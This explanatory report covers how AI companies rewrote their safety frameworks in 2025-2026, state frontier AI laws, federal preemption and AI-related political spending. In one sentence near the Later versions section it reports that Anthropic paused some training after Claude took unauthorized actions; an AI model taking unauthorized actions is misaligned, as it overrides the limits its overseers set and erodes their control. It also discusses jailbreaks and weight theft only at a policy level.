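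OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). As of the filing, no court had ruled on the state's claims.

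## Safety policies the companies rewrote, April 2025 to February 2026

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks, so the law's value depends partly on how companies change them. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened important rules in theirs. Strictly speaking, these changes did not break a promise, as a missed deadline would, because both companies had always described their frameworks as open to revision.

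### How a safety framework works

A framework is mostly a set of if-then rules. The company chooses a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. It decides which safeguards a model at that threshold needs, and what it will do if they aren't ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set fairly detailed rules. Under one of them, a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic had to show that its defences could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and that most attackers, including criminal gangs and terrorists, couldn't steal the model's weights.

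Anthropic also said it would treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of protection, such as blocking a model's answers on a subject. If those failed, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until it met the security standard. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps rarely.

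Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, whether its safeguards were good enough, and how to interpret anything ambiguous in the text. Even this fairly strict framework relied on insiders to rule against the company's commercial interests.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The 2023 version allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it rated the model's risk after safeguards as medium or lower. The new version requires safeguards before the release of any model with "high" capability in a dangerous area, but OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the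 adjustment publicly, check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has none, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still keep the promise. The check on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI carries it out itself.

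In February 2025, Google DeepMind had already presented the safeguards in its framework as recommendations for the whole field and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Its next revision, in September 2025, strengthened the framework by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

Anthropic had such a clause too, in a footnote to version 2.2. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate.

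Each clause is reasonable by itself, but together they could let one careless company weaken safeguards across the industry. Suppose a fourth developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards. OpenAI relaxes its requirements in response, and Anthropic and Google can then cite two rivals instead of one. No company has broken its framework, but the public has lost much of the protection it would have had if the other three had kept their safeguards.

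### Anthropic's security standard

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, mainly narrowed the group of employees Anthropic had to guard against. The ASL-3 security standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore covered only employees without such access, who would find it hardest to steal the weights.

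Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. But a single employee could post the weights online, where everyone could get an unguarded copy that Anthropic could never recall, whereas the company can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic may still have been right that a jailbreak was more likely, but it gave no estimate.

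Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards later that month, so it had narrowed the standard just before it needed to meet it. In March 2025, it had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. The timing could be innocent, since engineers often discover that a rule is pointless only when they try to apply it. But a company about to miss its own standard would also have had reason to change it then.

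### The pause promise and its replacement

In its original policy, Anthropic said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this general promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor described the change as replacing a "binary trigger" with more flexible responses.

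| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Use equally protective temporary measures, or withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of comparable models | No general duty to stop; delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Doubtful cases | Treat the model as over the threshold | Delay only with clear or strong evidence about competitors |
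| Weapons covered by thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Safeguards for much stronger models | To be defined later as ASL-4 | Recommended for the whole industry, with weaker promises by Anthropic itself |
| Regular publications | Summaries of test and safeguard reports at each release | Risk reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of goals |

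Both remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In February 2026, Anthropic defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

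Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, although this is when people outside the company might most want somebody to slow down.

The new policy also treats uncertainty differently. If Anthropic thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it is far ahead, that isn't clear evidence, so it doesn't have to delay. Under the old policy, 70 percent confidence that a model was below a threshold would hardly have been enough to skip the safeguards. Anthropic admits that it often won't know which situation applies and will have to use its best judgement.

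The new policy is also looser for models that are dangerous but not "highly capable". Anthropic still says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. But if these failed, the policy would no longer require it to withdraw the model or pause training. It would have to track and report noteworthy changes, usually in its next risk report.

In explaining the change, Anthropic described its old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This makes the old policy sound stricter than it was. The footnote in version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, and version 3.0 made that exception the normal rule.

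### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside review

Anthropic added two kinds of document in return. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. The company calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments" and grades its own progress towards them. One early goal was to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set this goal in February 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and met it on 6 October. That is a real achievement if the result is sound, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

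The risk reports are more useful to outsiders. In them, Anthropic must describe the risks that remain after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. It must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If it goes ahead partly because competitors are taking similar risks, it must describe what it did to encourage regulation, and the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the company's governance. Version 2.2 had required Anthropic only to share its decisions with the board and the trust.

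Anthropic requires outside experts to review a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their criticism. Anthropic (2026) said that its models didn't yet require such a review, although it was running trials. The reviewers can't block anything. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, but they need approval from the board and the trust when they rely heavily on the argument about competitors.

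### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues more fully that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

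Anthropic's other reasons had less to do with rivals. It had expected the thresholds to give clear warnings that would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial it supported also had ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

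Anthropic also argued that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause by making its future standards easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy, and announcing the change openly was more honest.

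Anthropic complained that the federal government had moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness. But it considered the policy a partial success, because ASL-3 had proved workable and other companies had adopted similar frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise describes such frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### How critics responded

In *The end of voluntary pauses*, Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, accused Anthropic of "playing word games" by writing that it "cannot commit" to following its own industry recommendations unilaterally. He thought "will not" would have been more accurate, and he had a point about the wording. A company can commit to stopping even if that would be very expensive. It can't commit to building a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, but even then Anthropic could have promised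 to wait.

Hashim also argued that promises to pause were supposed to give governments the political capital to impose a minimum level of safety on everyone, and that this had not happened. The frontier laws Anthropic cites don't disprove his claim, since SB 53, for example, sets no such minimum. He hoped the failure of these promises would strengthen the case for "measures that can't so easily be discarded".

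In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to make the change, but called it a "gut punch" and the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government. He didn't conclude that the company no longer cared about safety. In his view, Anthropic will now do whatever it thinks is right, and others must decide how far to trust it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was harsher, saying the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". She said that since its first policy it had worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from existing chatbots. Her criticism applies to the old policy as much as the new one, because a promise to pause over biological weapons would have done little about those harms.

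The rewrite came in the same week as a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Anthropic's models (CP24, 2026). Hashim found it ironic that the company took a stand in that dispute that its rivals seemed unwilling to take, while giving up a principle that had also set it apart.

### Later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows some changes that strengthened the policy and others that weakened it. In April the company said it "would strongly consider" pausing even outside the situations it had listed, and let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it agreed to disclose every redaction in its public reports, but promised unredacted copies to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff.

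It also redefined "highly capable", the term on which the two promises to delay depend. A model now qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible reason. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace would not count as a speed-up, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Suppose models normally improve ninefold a year, on a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, but would have improved only threefold this year without AI tools. The tools have then fitted two years' progress at the slower rate into one (3 × 3 = 9), but the overall pace hasn't changed, so this part of the definition isn't met. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend doesn't suggest runaway acceleration, which is what the threshold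 is meant to detect. The clarification could still postpone when its promises apply.

Anthropic did pause some work later in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had stopped some training to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. These pauses count against the claim that Anthropic would never stop unless a promise forced it to. But the company also decides when to resume, so outsiders have no fixed standard for judging when it may do so.

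### Do the rewrites prove the need for law?

Anthropic's main argument closely matches the earlier example of two companies that both skip a costly test because neither can rely on the other to run it. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. If so, a rule that binds every company would remove their main reason for going faster than they think is safe. The argument also explains how Anthropic could be advocating a pause in AI development by June 2026 after dropping its own promise of one. Fortune (2026) presented this as a contradiction, but a company can consistently want everyone to pause while refusing to pause alone.

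The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Anthropic acted on a prediction. It said no careless rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. Conditional promises can also work between companies that compete repeatedly and can see each other's precautions. Anthropic has made such a promise, to match safe competitors, but it depends on strong evidence about what they are doing. Even a law that only required companies to open their safety work to inspectors would strengthen that promise.

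Its other reasons support legislation less clearly. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, a regulator can't easily tell either. And if the necessary security is impossible without government help, a law requiring it would amount to a ban until the government helped. People who would welcome such a ban need to argue for it on grounds other than Anthropic's inconsistency.

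Some revisions also fix mistakes. Anthropic originally had to repeat its full tests every three months, and found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. A law might have kept the three-month rule for years.

The rewrites show that a company can drop a written promise to stop before the promise is needed. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure its policy "before we reach these higher levels". That was fairer than waiting until a model reached them, but it means the promise gave little protection in the situations it was written for.

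### Which laws would remove the freedom to rewrite

SB 53 didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, although the law had been in force for almost two months. The law also may not make everything in the Responsible Scaling Policy enforceable. Anthropic says it addresses legal requirements through other documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a court might decide that a promise found only in the voluntary policy isn't part of the framework the law requires the company to follow.

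Legislators could most directly remove companies' freedom to drop safeguards by setting legal minimums. If a statute required a certain level of security for any model that can help a novice build a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to provide it even if it deleted that safeguard from its own policy. The statute could leave the technical details to an independent standards board, as in American accounting, so that experts could correct a bad rule.

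A milder option would let companies keep writing their own frameworks but require approval from a regulator or licensed auditor before they weaken one. This would still use the companies' expertise and allow corrections like the one to Anthropic's testing schedule. Deciding what counts as weaker would be hard. Version 3.0 removed the general promise to pause but added risk reports and gave the board and the trust more power, so a reviewer would have to decide whether the additions made up for the loss.

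A general duty of reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, would apply whatever a company promised in its framework. But SB 1047 had courts compare developers with their peers, so a duty modeled on it would weaken if every company loosened its framework at the same time.

Under each of these laws, somebody would still have to judge whether a particular model has crossed the line. Model blocking would move the final decision from the company to a public authority, which could stop a model's training or release. The authority would face the same ambiguous tests as Anthropic, so the law should also assign the burden of proof. Anthropic's old rule, that a model counts as dangerous unless the developer can show otherwise, would also work in a statute. In the same document that dropped the pause, Anthropic wrote that the best way to implement its recommendations was probably for third parties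 to govern all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Advocates can reasonably ask Anthropic to support a bill that does this.

Even then, an American law couldn't bind developers in China. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Without one, Congress would hear the same argument that persuaded Anthropic, that stopping alone only helps less careful competitors. But repealing or amending the law would at least take a public vote, whereas Anthropic's board could approve version 3.0 on its own.

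## State laws, federal preemption and campaign money, late 2025 to summer 2026

In December 2025 New York became the second state with a frontier AI law, eight days after President Trump ordered his administration to fight state AI laws. By then AI investors and executives had put tens of millions of dollars into a campaign group that wanted Congress to override such laws, and in February 2026 Anthropic began to fund an opposing group. Such spending is evidence about a company only if the money came from the company, and in 2026 much of it came from executives and investors.

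### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

The New York Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Two Democrats, Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored it. According to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* (2025), the bill targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train. It also required independent audits.

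Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul's office had crossed out the bill's whole text and substituted wording almost identical to California's SB 53. New York governors can do this because they often agree to sign a bill only if legislators promise to amend it soon afterwards. City & State New York (2025) described a stalemate in which legislators refused to accept such a weak version until their leaders won back some of the original provisions. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December on condition that the Legislature rewrite it, and signed the rewritten law on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

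The rewrite removed the audits. It also replaced a test of computing power with a test of revenue, which narrowed the group of "large" developers with extra duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In return, Hochul agreed to create a new state office to receive incident reports, a job California gave to an existing agency.

The technology industry had asked for a weaker bill. The New York Law Journal (2025) wrote that technology companies and other interested parties pushed their views aggressively and led Hochul to temper it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits disappeared during months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that much of the resistance came from lobbying groups that represent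 technology companies.

Hochul had a decent argument for copying California, since companies had complained for years about a patchwork of state laws and could now follow nearly the same rules in both states. But that doesn't explain why the audit requirement had to be dropped. California's law neither required nor forbade audits, so a company could have obeyed both laws by hiring an auditor.

### Trump's order against state laws

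After the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium in July 2025, the White House and its allies in Congress tried again. According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), a draft executive order leaked on 20 November and the White House apparently paused it, while Congress failed a second time to pass a moratorium. Trump signed the order on 11 December.

AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and restricted some federal money, such as broadband grants, for states that didn't comply with the president's planned national framework. The order also told officials to draft a bill for Congress that would replace most state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome" federal standard. The law firm Moore & Van Allen's list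 of subjects the bill would leave to the states includes child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI, but not frontier safety.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so California's and New York's laws stayed in force, but the order could still discourage other states. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, to drop his AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia responded by attacking AI money in his campaign for the Utah Senate and won his race in June.

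Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) described the order as the result of months of lobbying by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google, and by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's lobbying was consistent with Altman's May 2025 Senate testimony, in which he asked for a single light-touch federal framework. It was harder to reconcile with his 2023 testimony, because the order sought to limit state rules without creating any federal safety duty to replace them. National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) argued that a footnote in OpenAI's March submission to the White House might undermine the order's legal foundation.

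Anthropic took the opposite side. In February 2026 it said it would fund work to oppose preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" (Anthropic, 2026). That condition left room for preemption, and Anthropic's own draft bill that autumn would have overridden some state laws.

Congress was slow to take up Trump's framework. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 offered much more than the December order because it combined limits on state laws with federal duties for developers.

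### Who pays for Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry.

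The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. In 2025 it and its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption.

Leading the Future had raised $75.54 million by 31 March 2026, according to federal filings compiled in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna $12.5 million each. Together, the four gave about 99 percent of the money. The group passes some of it to two super PACs, one for Democratic races and one for Republican races. By late November, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* had counted $37.3 million in spending by the network across 50 races. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, so the filings show only part of the network's funding.

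OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, that it had never donated to a super PAC or a candidate, that the Brockmans had given their money in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations. It also wrote that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI." According to Gizmodo, Brockman told Wired that AI would be the most important technology humanity had ever created and that what mattered most was "getting that right and making that benefit everyone". He and his wife also gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump.

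Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* found a closer connection between OpenAI and the super PAC than OpenAI's post suggested. Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, had advised on setting up the super PAC. People in AI policy circles also believed he had picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when asked. In May, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with the super PAC's two leaders.

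Leading the Future replied that no part of its network had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, and that Lehane had been consulted at the start but was no longer involved. These statements could all be true. Leamer also wrote that Leading the Future funds his group, so he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman's money, which would have reached him indirectly.

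The filings support OpenAI's claim that it wasn't a donor to the super PAC. But the two still seem connected, because OpenAI's president was one of the super PAC's biggest donors and OpenAI's head of policy helped start it. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a safety bill probably would not have been much reassured that the company itself hadn't donated.

Some of OpenAI's own staff pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May, and others gave money to a rival group. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, told Inc. (2026) that the donations suggested employees felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

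### Anthropic's $40 million

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic donated $20 million of company money to Public First Action and announced the donation. The nonprofit is led by two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. It wants more transparency from AI companies, controls on exports of AI chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic said that "vast resources" had gone to organisations that opposed such efforts and that it didn't want to stay uninvolved. It added that good AI governance would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

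Anthropic donated another $20 million on 21 July. By then it no longer thought transparency laws were enough. Anthropic (2026) wrote that governments should be able to check AI companies' safety claims, fine the companies and ultimately block dangerous models.

Public First Action has many other donors. Carson told Newsday (2026) that it had raised $30 million before Anthropic gave anything. By the end of June it had raised more than $80 million in total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's share was at most a quarter.

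Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's donations could pay for election campaigns. In February, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the money would back candidates. In July, Anthropic said that both donations were only for education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", a condition it hadn't mentioned when it announced the first one. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found in the filings that Public First Action sent nearly $10 million in the second quarter to a super PAC that supports Democrats.

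Public First Action had enough money from other donors to do this without using Anthropic's. But a condition like Anthropic's may have little effect. Suppose a group has $40 million and plans to spend $30 million on education and $10 million on elections. A company then gives it $10 million for education only. The group can spend the gift on education and move $10 million of its own money to elections, doubling its election spending without breaking the condition. The condition would matter only if the group used the gift for education work it wouldn't otherwise have done.

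The table separates what each company gave from what people connected with it gave.

| Source of money | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Nothing to super PACs or candidates, by its own account | $40 million to Public First Action, for education and policy only |
| Chief executive | Altman: a few thousand dollars to each of several campaigns and party groups in 2025 | Amodei: $1 million to Public First's bipartisan super PAC |
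| Other leaders and staff | Greg and Anna Brockman: $25 million to Leading the Future | Much of the $3.4 million that the same super PAC raised in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Investors | Andreessen and Horowitz: $50 million to Leading the Future | Chris Larsen: about $3.5 million pledged to support Alex Bores |

Gizmodo reported Altman's donations. He had also given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund after the 2024 election. Political spending by OpenAI's investors is weak evidence about OpenAI itself, because one of them, Andreessen Horowitz, has long had its own objections to state AI laws and invests in many other technology companies.

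Anthropic's political spending matched its public statements better than the spending of OpenAI's president, Brockman, matched OpenAI's. Amodei had argued for transparency laws and against the moratorium, and Anthropic then funded a group that wanted the same things. OpenAI said it favoured "strong safety standards" while Brockman paid for a campaign against politicians who had tried to pass such standards. OpenAI can't control how Brockman spends his own money, but Altman could have said publicly that he disagreed.

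### The Bores campaign

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, who ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The group's leaders objected to his work on the RAISE Act and called his views extreme. By February its network had spent $1.1 million against him, and Public First Action's Democratic arm had responded by spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

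The sums grew quickly after that. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the final spending at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. The network spent more opposing Bores than on any other candidate in the country.

Vlasto said the fight proved that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funded were trying to buy a seat for Bores. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, called it a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Bores answered that the dispute was over whether to regulate powerful companies, and that his supporters included teachers and tech workers as well as AI safety advocates. Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who invests in Anthropic, said "OpenAI's threats" led him to help Bores. OpenAI would say that the threats came from Leading the Future. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had not paid for any advertisements in the race.

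Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Democratic assemblyman. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives the count as 39.1 to 35.0 percent. Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either. Carson had said before the vote that his group would win either way.

It is hard to know whether the advertisements against Bores worked. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.

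Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat one supporter of the RAISE Act in a district where another supporter was the favourite. The spending makes more sense as a warning to other politicians than as an attempt to send an opponent of regulation to Congress. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed SB 1047, told Rogelberg that both sides were partly trying to send politicians a message. He said Leading the Future wanted them to know that it would target them if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First Action wanted them to know that they could count on its help.

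By early June, Leading the Future had endorsed the amended RAISE Act, after opposing Bores' original version. The endorsement is hard to reconcile with the group's stated reason for fighting state laws, which was that Congress should set the rules, because the amended act is also a state law. It is consistent with the group's dislike of Bores, who wanted a stronger law.

### Two Illinois bills

In Illinois, OpenAI first supported a bill to protect developers from lawsuits and then one to require audits of them. State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the first bill, SB 3444, on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). It would have shielded frontier developers from liability if their models caused the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*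 (Tolomia, 2026), the shield would have applied only if the company had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

The second condition would have given companies a reason to publish those reports. But in exchange, the bill would have shielded them from liability for the worst disasters, though not for smaller ones. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a safety check, and its model then helps an attacker cause $2 billion in damage. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims could at least try to recover their losses from the developer. Under SB 3444, they would have had no claim if the developer had published its reports and a court found it careless rather than reckless. If the attack had caused only $500 million in damage and few injuries, the shield wouldn't have applied.

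Anthropic came out against the bill in April. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for the company, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). The bill would have given Anthropic the same protection as OpenAI, so the company was arguing against its own legal interests. Its position was consistent with its 2024 proposal for SB 1047, which relied on holding developers liable after a catastrophe.

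OpenAI's support is much harder to reconcile with what it said in 2024. That year, Jason Kwon told Scott Wiener that the federal government, not the states, should deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models. Less than two years later, OpenAI backed a state bill that covered the same risks and would have made the company harder to sue.

After employees expressed disappointment, OpenAI dropped SB 3444 and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Anthropic also supported it. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

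SB 315 largely resembles SB 53, but it also requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Both law firms say that neither California nor New York requires audits, but WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported that New York requires a single audit.

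The audits would catch some breaches that, under SB 53, employees and watchdog groups have to discover. If a company skipped a test that its framework promised, an auditor with access to its records could find out. But the auditor compares the company's conduct with the company's own framework, so the company could still delete the promise before the audit. The fines also remain small for firms of this size.

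TechNet, a trade association, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection has some merit, since OpenAI and The Midas Project read the same framework in opposite ways in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But companies write these frameworks, and clearer wording can make audits less subjective.

OpenAI took a modest risk by supporting SB 315. The bill was popular with legislators, but TechNet opposed its audits, and at least one group funded by Andreessen Horowitz opposed the whole bill. Independent audits were one of the three things Altman asked the Senate for in 2023. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, which required them, but its lobbying on SB 315 matched his testimony. The order of events suggests that pressure from employees helped change the company's position, though OpenAI may also have seen that SB 315 was likely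 to pass.

Build American AI also endorsed SB 315, shortly after OpenAI did and only once the bill had passed. Transformer noticed that the network's messages had started to follow OpenAI's policy while the network kept funding candidates who opposed strict regulation.

Lehane now calls OpenAI's approach "reverse federalism", in which the California, New York and Illinois laws set the standard for a federal one. This position replaces the company's old complaint about a patchwork of state laws, and critics can check it. If OpenAI means it, the company should oppose any federal bill that cancels Illinois' audits without requiring audits at least as strict.

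## New calls for mandatory rules and a new voluntary accord, June to October 2026

The state frontier laws mostly require companies to publish and follow their safety policies. Anthropic had backed those laws, but in June 2026 it said transparency was no longer enough and called for the government to have the power to keep dangerous models off the market. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules in September. Later that month, leaders of both companies signed another voluntary commitment at the White House.

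### Anthropic's June proposals

On 10 June Anthropic published a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, and an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he had changed his advice to governments. He wrote that disclosure laws had been the right choice while nobody knew what form the dangers would take, because rules written too early often aim at the wrong thing. He said Anthropic had seen this with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, where requirements that hardly matter can end up taking 95 percent of the compliance effort. But he thought it was now "time to go beyond transparency" because the risks had become clear, above all since an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

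He had told Newsom in August 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. He asked for them about 22 months later, slightly sooner than he had estimated.

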